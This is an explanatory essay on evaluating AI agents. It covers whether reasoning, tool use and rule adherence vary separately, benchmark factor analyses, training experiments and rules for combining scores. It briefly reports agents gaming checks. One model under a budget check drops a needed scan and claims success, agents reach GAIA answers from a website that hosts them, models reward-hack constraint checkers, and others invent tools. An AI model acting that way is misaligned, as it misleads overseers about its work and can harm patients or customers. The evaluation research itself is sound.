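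A task that is too easy can also make a strong model and a weak one look alike. *OrchBench* (2026) tests plans for dividing work among several agents. It replayed plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini in a simulation that filled in any missing transfers of information between agents and prevented any loss when text was compressed. Both models then scored about 0.933 for quality. Either missing transfers and compression loss accounted for the whole difference in quality between the plans, or the remaining task was too easy to reveal any other difference.

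Controlling a task more tightly makes it less like real work. Maekawa and colleagues argue that many real jobs have the same structure as their test tasks, such as finding a hotel, then a tour nearby, then a taxi for afterwards. But real tools have informative names, so an agent can guess that it needs the hotel's address before it searches for tours. Many real tools would also return an error when given a wrong input, whereas FuncBenchGen's functions return a random number with no warning. Agents would therefore probably find it easier to work out the order of calls in an airline's system than in FuncBenchGen. The benefit of repeating known values seems more likely to carry over, because an agent with informative tools still has to remember what they returned.

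The extra runs are affordable for some models. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, a τ²-bench run cost about 15 cents in 2025. Running each telecom task four times under eight conditions would take 3,648 runs and cost about $530. The runs also take time. Yang and colleagues estimate that interaction with the environment, including the simulated customer, takes 41% of evaluation time on τ²-bench. ACE-Bench avoids most of this delay by answering tool calls from stored files.

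Measuring interactions takes the most data. In the invented refund example, with 1,600 runs in total, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 2.5 points for the effect of the plan and 5 points for its interaction with enforcement. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the effect of the plan would take four times as many runs.

A smaller design would test only the original task, each kind of help alone, and all three together. In the example, the separate gains would be 20, 10 and 20 points, which add up to the 50-point gain from all three. They add up because the negative interaction between planning and enforcement cancels out two smaller positive ones, but the tester might conclude that there were no interactions.

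## Whether the three abilities vary independently

The makers of Amazon's SOP-Bench describe procedural reasoning, tool use and constraint adherence as "orthogonal". That could mean any of three things:

- Different definitions: an agent can fail at one ability without failing at the others.
- Separate control: a developer can improve one ability without changing the others.
- No correlation: across models, a score for one ability gives no information about the scores for the others.

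The three failed refund runs in the airline example already show that the definitions differ. Separate control and correlation are questions about real models, and one answer doesn't settle the other. Suppose a company has a separate set of training data for each ability, and each set improves only that ability. The company uses more of all three sets for every new model:

| Model | Reasoning | Tool use | Adherence |
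|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 2025 | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| 2026 | 90% | 90% | 85% |

These scores are perfectly correlated, so anyone who knows one of them can work out the other two. But the company can still control the abilities separately. If it had left the extra adherence data out of the 2026 model's training, that model would have scored 90% on procedural reasoning, 90% on tool use and 70% on constraint adherence.

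A correlation of zero between reasoning and adherence across models can also mislead. Training for reasoning might weaken adherence while other improvements in newer models strengthen both, and the two effects could cancel out.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Researchers often use principal component analysis to look for correlations among many benchmarks. The method starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. Each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.

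If three benchmarks use the same scale and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + 2r) / 3 of the variation. For the imaginary company's models, r is 1, so the share is 100%. If the scores were unrelated, r would be 0 and the share would be a third.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captures about half of the variance in the scores. All the benchmarks listed for it have positive weights, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others.

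The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. It separates agent tasks, such as office work and operating a desktop computer, from tests of vision and advanced maths. Several Claude models are at the agentic end and several OpenAI models are at the other, hence the title. The method always makes its components uncorrelated, so their lack of correlation doesn't show that agentic ability is unrelated to general ability.

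Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on the analysis give the last two figures the other way round and count 15 benchmarks.)

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2, from 2019, will rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any benchmark, whatever it measures. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose models span a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly for this reason.

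Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, such as the imaginary company's, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

Benchmark scores would look much the same under both explanations. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models of the time weren't exceptional at advanced maths. It suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers haven't trained for, to see whether the scores still follow general capability.

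### One factor, three or four

Other researchers have used factor analysis, a related method that explains correlations between test scores by a few hidden abilities, called factors, but their results conflict. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

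The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the three factors are correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51. Larger models tend to score higher on all three. The published figures imply that, at a fixed model size, the correlation is about 0.25 between comprehension and reasoning, and almost zero between language modelling and reasoning. So size may explain much of the correlation between these abilities. The estimates are imprecise, though, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the three-factor model fits its data less well than social scientists normally require.

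The number of factors may also change as models develop. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding. The first component captured 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. This is consistent with growing specialization, but the later group contains only four models.

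The ADeLe Team, which defines 18 abilities in advance instead of searching for factors, attributes the conflicting results to changing models and a narrow choice of benchmarks. It also points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that all the models have or all lack. For example, if every agent in a sample asked for confirmation before paying a refund, their scores for asking would not vary and no factor could represent this ability, even though an airline would still need its agents to have it.

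A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's single index has four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. It predicts missing scores better than a single-axis model does. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits produced different sets of axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Planning, tool use and rule-following would all fall under the agentic axis, so the extension provides little evidence of how they relate to each other.

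### Predicting agent scores from cheaper tests

If agents' success depends on abilities that simpler tests already measure, those tests should predict that success. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested this with 14 models. They took questions from 19 benchmarks that don't involve agents and selected the 100 that best predicted scores on each of four agent benchmarks. To check the predictions, they left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the prediction formula using the other 13, then predicted the omitted model's score.

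The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, and their rank correlation with the real scores was 0.81. The questions cost less than 1% as much to run as the full agent benchmarks.

The questions PACE selects don't necessarily test the skills the agents need. SWE-Bench Verified, one of the four agent benchmarks, tests whether agents can fix software bugs and contains no images. Yet 65 of the 100 questions that PACE selected for it involve images, and only seven involve writing code. Song and colleagues explain that the visual questions separate the leading models more sharply, while most of the models can already answer the coding ones. The method seems to work partly because strong models tend to be strong at everything. That makes it useful for ranking models but unreliable for identifying which ability an agent lacks.

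### The missing measure of adherence

None of the benchmarks that Epoch AI lists for its two components, and none of Krakauer's four, measures whether an agent keeps to its operator's rules during a run. PACE comes closest, because its questions include some from IFEval, a test of whether a written answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. But Song and colleagues label all 19 of their source benchmarks as tests of instruction following, so the label can't show how much that ability matters. The four agent benchmarks also rely on outcome checks, which miss most rule-breaking during a run. These datasets therefore can't show whether constraint adherence is independent of reasoning or tool use.

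More direct evidence comes from AgentLTL, the benchmark that expresses rules in temporal logic. Elkoussy and Perez report a correlation of about 0.60 between compliance and accuracy across 84 combinations of seven models and 12 types of procedure, so either score accounts for only about a third of the variance in the other (0.60² = 0.36). But the correlation combines differences between models with differences between procedures, and a difficult procedure could lower both scores even if the two abilities were unrelated across models.

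*Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) also reports that, among the eight models tested, the more capable ones generally comply better. Its main score requires an agent to complete the task as well as follow the rules, so some correlation with capability is built in.

Model size has no consistent effect on constraint adherence. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) pressures agents to meet a performance target and compares a smaller and a larger model from each of two families. The larger model behaved worse in one family and better in the other. In one task, the smaller Qwen3.6 model had to plan a patient's tests, and an automatic check approved any plan costing up to $500. The model chose three cheap laboratory tests, dismissed an abdominal scan as over budget and "not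 necessary initially", and reported success.

There is similar evidence about safety, which overlaps with adherence but isn't the same, since an agent could refuse every harmful request and still ignore an airline's refund policy. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) finds that the correlation between capability and safety among models from the same organization is sometimes positive, sometimes negative, and close to zero on average. Safety also differs widely between organizations, even after adjusting for capability, which suggests that developers' choices matter. On one of the paper's tests, 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request, so the test can't distinguish between those 11, which is the problem the ADeLe Team describes.

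### Training one ability and measuring another

A training experiment compares a model with an earlier version of itself. The model's size, maker and original training stay the same, so a change in its scores must come from the extra training or from chance. If training in maths raises the model's maths score and lowers its constraint-adherence score, one general ability can't explain both changes.

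Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, did this with a benchmark called MathIF. It has 420 maths problems, each with one to three added constraints that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case or ending with a given phrase. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths in several ways. They used fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. The middle column is its average score on separate maths tests:

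| Training | Maths score | Met every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 23.1% | 7.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 32.8% | 7.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 28.4% | 10.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format bonus | 24.8% | 14.5% |

Fine-tuning halved the share of answers that met every constraint. With 420 problems, this eight-point drop is too large to be a sampling error, although another training run might give a different result. When training included a format bonus, a small extra reward for marking off the reasoning with special symbols, the model gained 11 points in maths and lost only 1.5 in constraint following, so improving maths doesn't have to make constraint following much worse. But the same bonus didn't help Qwen2.5-Math 7B.

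Fu and colleagues conclude that models that reason better often follow instructions worse. In their published results for 23 models, however, maths accuracy without constraints has a correlation of about +0.77 with the share of problems on which the model met every constraint. Both findings can be true because the models also differ in size, design and training. A developer who saw only the correlation might expect maths training to improve constraint following, but in this experiment it made constraint following worse.

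The loss seems to come partly from long reasoning. When the researchers repeated the constraint at the end of Qwen3 32B's reasoning, just before the answer, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow many of the constraints it had broken, and it may have lost track of them while reasoning.

### Better tool calls and more invented ones

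Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether models know when not to call a tool. They wrote requests that each need a particular tool, such as one for the current time in a named village, and then withheld that tool. The model should say that it can't help. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning to reason before calling tools, and compared it with the original:

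| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a tool when it had none | 34.8% | 90.2% |
| Misused or invented a tool when it had only an irrelevant one | 54.7% | 100% |
| Score on tool calls over several turns | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| IFEval score | 62.4% | 59.8% |

The model got better at calling tools that existed but much worse at recognizing when it had no suitable one. Both skills are part of tool use, so even the parts of a single ability can change in opposite directions. Training on school maths problems without tools also increased the number of invented calls.

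Yin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to reasoning. In a matched training run without the reasoning step, the model invented tools in only 41.4% of cases. But that model also learned less, with its reward on the training task rising from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the model that reasoned. So part of the difference could come from how much each model changed rather than from reasoning itself.

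Adding a rule to the prompt against using tools that weren't provided made little difference, and the trained model still invented tools 87.5% of the time. Its IFEval score had hardly changed. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows written instructions, would therefore have missed this severe failure and is a poor substitute for testing adherence during a run.

The effect was much smaller in newer models. Qwen3 32B invented tools in 5.1% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 8.8% with it on.

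### Evidence of separate control

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained in both directions. They gave one copy of Qwen3 8B reinforcement learning in maths and another copy reinforcement learning in following written constraints, then tested both on 290 MathIF problems. The last column of this table multiplies the share of correct answers by the share that met every constraint:

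| Training | Correct | Met every constraint | Both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| Maths | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Constraints | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 16.2% |

Each kind of training improved its own target and barely changed the other, as expected if the two abilities are controlled separately. The share of answers that passed both tests is also close to the product of the two pass rates, as expected if correctness and constraint following are independent across answers. Cao and colleagues' gated success rates were similarly close to the product of the pass rates on their separate checks.

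Other results in the same study were mixed. Maths training raised the model's average success on IFEval by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded fell by 9.8 points. The model became more consistent, with more prompts on which it always succeeded and more on which it always failed. Training a maths-trained model on constraints sharply lowered its maths score. Limiting how far the model could change during this training preserved most of its maths ability but gave the smallest gains in constraint following. Wei and colleagues did only one training run per setting, so some of these differences may not recur.

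Constraint training can also make answers worse. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way met more constraints but gave worse answers, because a program that checks only the constraints will accept a response with almost no content. When they added a bonus meant to preserve quality, the models met more constraints with little or no loss of quality. *STAIF* (2026) cites another method that improved instruction following while preserving reasoning. The trade-off therefore depends at least partly on what the training rewards.

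These experiments used constraints on written text, which a model seldom has reason to break. Elkoussy and Perez trained an agent on rules about tool calls, but in their tasks the agent also needs to follow the procedure to get the answer. An experiment closer to the airline example would train an agent to plan better, then count the forbidden refunds it pays when customers plead.

### Reasoning and tool use in the same model

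Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, studied small models that answer questions by searching for documents. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built the University of California's SOPBench.) They trained one copy of a model only on the text of its tool calls, another only on the rest of its text, which they count as reasoning, and a third on both. For each question, they estimated an interaction between the two kinds of training. If s is a model's success rate and z = log(s / (1 − s)), their equations reduce to

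interaction = z(both) − z(reasoning only) − z(tools only) + z(untrained)

The interaction was negative for most questions, and Li and colleagues conclude that the two abilities interfere with each other. But a negative value can also mean that the gains overlap. If the untrained model succeeds 40% of the time, each partly trained copy 60%, and the copy trained on both 65%, the interaction is about −0.6, even though the copy trained on both does best. The negative values were concentrated on questions that either partly trained copy could already answer well, where overlap is most likely.

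Li and colleagues also use "orthogonal" in another sense. They found that the parameter changes that would improve reasoning are nearly perpendicular to those that would improve tool use. They attribute the interference to this, but the explanation seems incomplete. A small step in one direction has almost no effect on progress in a perpendicular one, so the two kinds of training would conflict directly only if their directions were partly opposed.

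Their last experiment is stronger evidence of interference. They froze the original model and added two small sets of parameters, one trained only on tool calls and the other only on reasoning. This model averaged 39.9% accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 33.6% for a model that used the same parameters for both. A single added set with the same total size did no better than the shared model, so the extra parameters can't explain the gain. When both models received the same documents, the one with separate parameters still gave more correct answers, which suggests that sharing had weakened the other model's reasoning as well as its searches.

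## Whether benchmarks should report the three separately

A benchmark score is good evidence about an ability only if the benchmark measures that ability. Researchers call this construct validity, a term from psychology. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. The makers of 61.2% of these benchmarks had defined what they were measuring as a composite of several abilities. The paper recommends that such benchmarks measure each ability separately, because the results are then easier to interpret.

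For agents, the case for following this advice has four premises:

1. Procedural reasoning, tool use and constraint adherence are distinct.
2. Testers can measure them separately well enough.
3. Knowing the separate scores would change somebody's decision, such as what to repair or where to deploy an agent.
4. A single total can't supply that knowledge.

If all four are true, separate scores are useful. Whether they are worth publishing also depends on the resources needed to produce them and how developers respond to them.

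### One ability or three

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and in Epoch AI's analysis a single component captures about half of the variance in scores. If all three scores reflected one general ability, each would be a noisy measurement of it, and averaging them would be better than reporting them separately because the noise would partly cancel out.

However, the general factor may mostly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that larger models do better on nearly everything, so a method that ignores size will find one dominant "ability" that actually reflects size. Modelling size separately made the dominant factor disappear. The remaining abilities also predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a rival method did. The data came from text tasks, though, so they don't show how many abilities agents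 have.

The general factor also seems weakest in the areas closest to constraint adherence. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that most benchmarks on a leaderboard measured something similar, but that TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model resists common biases, measured something different. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that a composite of general-knowledge tests tracked agents' task success but did not consistently track their safety.

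Even if reasoning and adherence had a correlation of 0.9 across models, about a fifth of the variance in adherence would be unexplained (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). Some models could therefore follow constraints better or worse than their reasoning scores would predict, and a company about to deploy a model needs to know whether that model is one of them.

### Whether the tests measure what they claim to

A valid test of adherence should agree with other tests of adherence, and agree less with tests of other abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that researchers should define an ability by its expected relations to other abilities, then check whether the scores show those relations. For adherence, a tester might predict that the score will fall when customers plead, rise when the prompt repeats the rule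 just before the refund, and barely change when the agent has more tools. If adding tools lowers the adherence score as much as the tool-use score, the adherence test is probably measuring something else.

Current safety tests do badly by the first standard. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and measured the agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. The benchmarks cover different risks, such as harmful requests from users and malicious instructions hidden in documents, so each could still be a valid test of one kind of safety. But a buyer couldn't use any one of them to measure an agent's safety in general.

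Individual tests can also have basic flaws. In R-Judge, models judge whether records of agents' behaviour are safe. According to *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the models tested. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) points out that in simulated markets, the setting can create some of the behaviour that researchers attribute to the agent. Similarly, in a customer service test, an agent that gives in easily could look firm if the simulated customer accepts every refusal at once.

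Another objection is that real work combines the abilities, so separate tests may be poor predictors of how well an agent does it. Mohammadi and colleagues compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing a whole car. An agent that passes separate tests on a refund policy and a refund tool might still fail to apply the policy while handling an error from the tool, and neither test would reveal this.

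The evidence on prediction is mixed. The 100 cheap questions that Song and colleagues selected predicted agents' scores well, but many of them had no obvious connection to the agents' work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. In the planning track, the public ranking correlated with the ranking on hidden tasks at 0.69. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

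Patel and colleagues use these results to argue against leaderboards that rank agents by a single total, and propose ranking them by how well their results hold up on new tasks. But the competition already scored planning and execution separately, and at least one of those rankings may not have transferred to new tasks, so separate scores aren't necessarily reliable.

A tester can get separate scores from the whole task, either by checking the trace for each kind of fault or by changing one feature of the task and measuring the effect. Isolated tests can then help explain the result. Bean and colleagues recommend using them this way for skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a particular format. A tester who also measures formatting alone is less likely to mistake bad formatting for bad reasoning.

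### Users want the right result

A customer who receives the right refund has no reason to care which record the agent opened first. Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends grading what an agent produced over grading the path it took, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks.

Still, neither company recommends looking only at the final result. Anthropic suggests giving partial credit to a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. It also suggests grading each dimension of a task with a separate LLM judge. Instead of a rigid sequence, Google suggests having a judge decide whether the agent's chosen steps solved the problem "successfully and safely", which requires looking at the steps.

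The operator also has to consider later customers. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that skips the identity check because the caller has given a booking number. The caller turns out to be the account holder, so no harm is done, but an impostor who guessed a booking number could gain access to an account the same way.

The objection is therefore a good reason to ignore harmless differences between routes, but not to ignore steps that the policy requires.

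### Whether anyone would act on the scores

Each kind of fault has different remedies. If an agent refunds ineligible tickets, the airline can make the refund tool reject them. If the agent enters the wrong booking numbers, the airline can redesign the tool to offer a list of the customer's bookings. An agent that can't work out the steps may need a written procedure or a better model. An agent that plans well but sometimes breaks rules could still prepare refunds for an employee to approve.

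Separate scores can also show whether a slower setting is worth using. Patel and colleagues describe a test in which turning on a model's reasoning mode raised its clarity score from 61% to 92% and cut invented content from 12% to 5%. It didn't improve data retrieval or the order of the agent's steps, and the process took 21.5% longer. If an operator's agent was retrieving the wrong data, the setting would have added time without fixing the problem.

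A developer can get some of this information without extra scores by reading the traces of failed runs. Anthropic says it doesn't take a score at face value until somebody has read some of the transcripts. Buyers usually can't do this because they see only the leaderboard. However, Princeton University's *HAL* (Holistic Agent Leaderboard) publishes full traces, encrypted to keep them out of automated data collection, along with a program to decrypt them. Anyone can then count the faults they care about, although few buyers will have time to read thousands of traces.

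### Cost and gaming

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or a little under $2 per run. Checking the traces of completed runs adds much less to the cost, especially when ordinary code does the checking.

Isolated tests are cheaper still. At the per-question costs Song and colleagues estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified would cost about $595. Full runs of PlanBench for planning, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard for tool calls and IFEval for written instructions would together cost about $74. But a test of adherence during an agent's run would probably cost more than IFEval.

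The larger expense is probably people's time, because somebody has to write the rules as checks, look for valid ways to complete a task that the checks would reject, and compare the LLM judges with human reviewers. Princeton has paused adding new models to *HAL*'s main leaderboard while its researchers concentrate on measuring reliability.

More scores also give developers more targets to game. When Yoon and colleagues trained models to satisfy constraint checks, the models met more constraints but gave worse answers. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimize reliability scores in the same way, without fixing the underlying faults.

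A single success rate is no more reliable than separate scores. GAIA is a benchmark of research tasks that often require browsing the web. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that hosted GAIA's answers. A check of only the final answer would pass these runs, though a check of the agent's recorded steps could catch them.

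Publishing opposing scores together makes each one harder to game. When Anthropic tested web search, it included questions that needed a search and questions that didn't, because testing only the first kind could produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a developer could raise an agent's adherence score by training it to refuse every request, but its completion score would fall sharply.

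### How the choice of rule can decide the winner

A buyer usually has to choose one agent, so somebody has to combine the scores. Reporting even a second number can change the choice. On *HAL*'s version of the τ-bench airline tasks, one agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and another using o4-mini both scored 56%, but the first cost $42.11 to test and the second $11.36.

With three abilities, the result can depend entirely on the rule for combining them. This table shows three imaginary airline agents after 1,000 runs each, assuming that the tester can identify every fault:

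| | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 99% | 86% | 75% | C |
| Correct tool use | 99% | 85% | 76% | C |
| Rules kept | 60% | 84% | 98% | E |
| Success rate, ignoring rules | 98% | 73% | 69% | C |
| Average of the three abilities | 86% | 85% | 83% | C |
| Product of the three abilities | 59% | 61% | 56% | D |
| Lowest of the three abilities | 60% | 84% | 75% | D |
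| Gated score | 59% | 62% | 68% | E |
| Threshold: rules kept in at least 95% of runs | Fails | Fails | Passes | E |

In the average, agent C's excellent steps and tool use make up for breaking a rule in 40% of its runs. With equal weights, one point gained on steps cancels one point lost on rules. Changing the weights changes how much one score can offset another. If rules count twice, the averages become 80%, 85% and 87%, and the order of the agents reverses.

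Averages can hide serious faults. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) scored health advice on seven scales and combined them into a weighted total. According to one LLM judge, using several agents instead of one raised the average total from 1.70 to 1.80. But the researchers also counted critical failures separately, and the share of answers with one stayed close to the single agent's 15%.

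**The product** penalizes uneven scores more. One more point on rules would add almost a full point to agent C's product, while one more point on steps would add only 0.6. A high score can still make up for a low one, unless the low one is zero. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes the fourth root of the product of four scores. The models' totals ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, even though every model's lowest component score was 0.36 or less.

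**The minimum** of the three scores prevents a strength from making up for a weakness, but it leaves out the two higher scores. An agent that scored 84% on all three would tie with agent D, even though D is slightly better at steps and tool use.

A gate is applied to each run individually. Agent E has the best gated score, about 12 points above its product score, because its step and tool faults tend to occur in the same runs.

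A gated score gives an agent no credit for a run in which it breaks a rule, but an agent that breaks rules often can still score higher overall by completing more tasks. Suppose one agent completes 70% of requests properly and breaks a rule in the other 30%, while another completes 65% properly and declines the rest. The first has the higher gated score, but most airlines would prefer the second.

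**A threshold** prevents this by rejecting any agent that breaks too many rules, however many tasks it completes. The buyer can then use another selection rule to choose among the agents that pass. The level of the threshold matters a lot. If the airline required 80% instead of 95%, agent D, which has a higher average than agent E, would also pass.

Chance also affects whether an agent meets a threshold. An agent that keeps the rules 96% of the time will score below 95% in nearly one out of five tests of 200 runs each. Testers should therefore report the uncertainty in each score. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

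With **a profile with no total**, there is a clear winner only if one agent scores at least as well as the others on all three measures. None of the three agents in the table does, so a buyer who wanted a ranking would have to choose a rule for comparing the profiles.

### When strengths can pay for weaknesses

An operator can reasonably trade one fault against another if it can put a price on both. For example, a planning failure and a tool failure may both leave a refund unfinished, so an employee has to complete it. If the two failures cost the same, the operator can add them together.

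Suppose finishing a refund by hand costs the airline $5. Over 1,000 runs, agent C leaves 20 refunds unfinished and agent E leaves 310, so agent C saves $1,450 compared with agent E. But agent C breaks a rule in 400 runs and agent E in only 20. Agent C is cheaper overall only if the average violation costs less than about $3.80. The average might be that low if the violations are badly formatted messages, but not if many of them are forbidden refunds of $240.

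Prices are less useful for rare disasters, such as giving a stranger access to a customer's account, because an operator may have no good estimate of the cost and no way to reverse the damage. A threshold makes more sense for the rules against such disasters, and it should apply to each of those rules separately. Otherwise, an agent could break a serious rule and still pass by keeping hundreds of trivial ones.

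The same agent may be acceptable in one job and not in another. A constraint violation wastes a little time if an employee approves every refund, but it costs money if the agent pays customers directly.

### An early gate for web agents

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) was among the early benchmarks to give agents a gated score. It tests agents that operate websites for managing software projects, online shops and customer records. Its later version has 375 tasks with 3,057 policies attached. The policies cover six areas, including getting the user's consent, staying within authorized parts of the site, and not inventing data.

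The gated score is called completion under policy, or CuP. For one task, it is

CuP = C × (1 if the agent broke no policy, otherwise 0)

C is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. The benchmark's overall CuP is the average across tasks. Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all using GPT-4o, and counted a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded:

| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Passed under policy in all three attempts |
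|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | about 34% | 20% | 5% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 3% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 2% |

On average, agents completed 24.3% of tasks and completion under policy (CuP) was 15.0%, so about 38% of completed tasks involved a violation. The agents are now out of date, but the results illustrate several problems with interpreting a gated score.

AWM has the highest CuP because it completed more tasks, even though it failed to get the user's consent 37 times, compared with four times for WorkArena-Legacy. A company that cared about consent would need to see the separate counts.

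Levy and colleagues explain that WebVoyager's two scores are close together because it seldom reached the situations where the policies applied, so the small gap is not evidence of good behaviour. Their measure of risk has the same weakness, since it divides violations by all the policies in an area, including those the agent never had a chance to break. Dividing by the policies it encountered would be fairer.

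A gate also becomes harder to pass as the number of rules grows. CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with the most, while ordinary completion barely changed. Some of this drop occurs because each extra rule is another chance to fail, as each extra step is in a long task. Gated scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of rules.

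Levy and colleagues describe their six areas as orthogonal and left out each one in turn. The correlation between completion and CuP rose every time, from 0.48 to between 0.50 and 0.63. They conclude that violations in every area reduce task completion. But CuP becomes more like ordinary completion when there are fewer rules to break, so the correlation would probably have risen even if violations had no effect on completion.

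### A leaderboard with several dimensions

Princeton's reliability evaluation, part of *HAL*, publishes a profile alongside accuracy, its name for the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some tools fail. Their twelve metrics fall into four dimensions:

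- consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar steps and cost about the same
- robustness: how much of the agent's accuracy survives rewording, format changes and tool failures
- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how often the agent breaks a constraint, and how serious the violations are

Of the leaderboard's dimensions, only safety closely matches one of the three abilities, constraint adherence, since it includes a compliance score. The leaderboard shows that publishing several dimensions is practical, but it doesn't test whether procedural reasoning, tool use and constraint adherence are the right ones to publish.

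Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of the first three dimensions, leaving safety out and treating it as a hard constraint. They argue that including safety in the average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

However, their safety score can hide the same agent:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

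Severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks and one that commits a minor violation in 4% both score 0.99. The leaderboard also shows compliance and severity separately, so readers can tell these agents apart.

Leaving safety out of the total can also rank agents in an order some buyers wouldn't want. The agent ranked second for reliability has a compliance score of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the agent ranked third. A buyer who looked only at the ranking would miss that the second-ranked agent broke constraints about six times as often.

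### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that models released over 24 months became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The dimensions of reliability also improved at different rates. Recent models break fewer constraints and estimate their own confidence more realistically, but they are not much more consistent.

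On the leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because an agent can have low accuracy and still score well for reliability. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails the task therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. The least accurate of the 15 agents has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

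The formula corrects an earlier version that gave zero to every task on which the runs had different outcomes, even if four out of five succeeded. Under the new formula, four out of five scores 0.36. Four outside readers were able to spot the mistake because the researchers had published the method.

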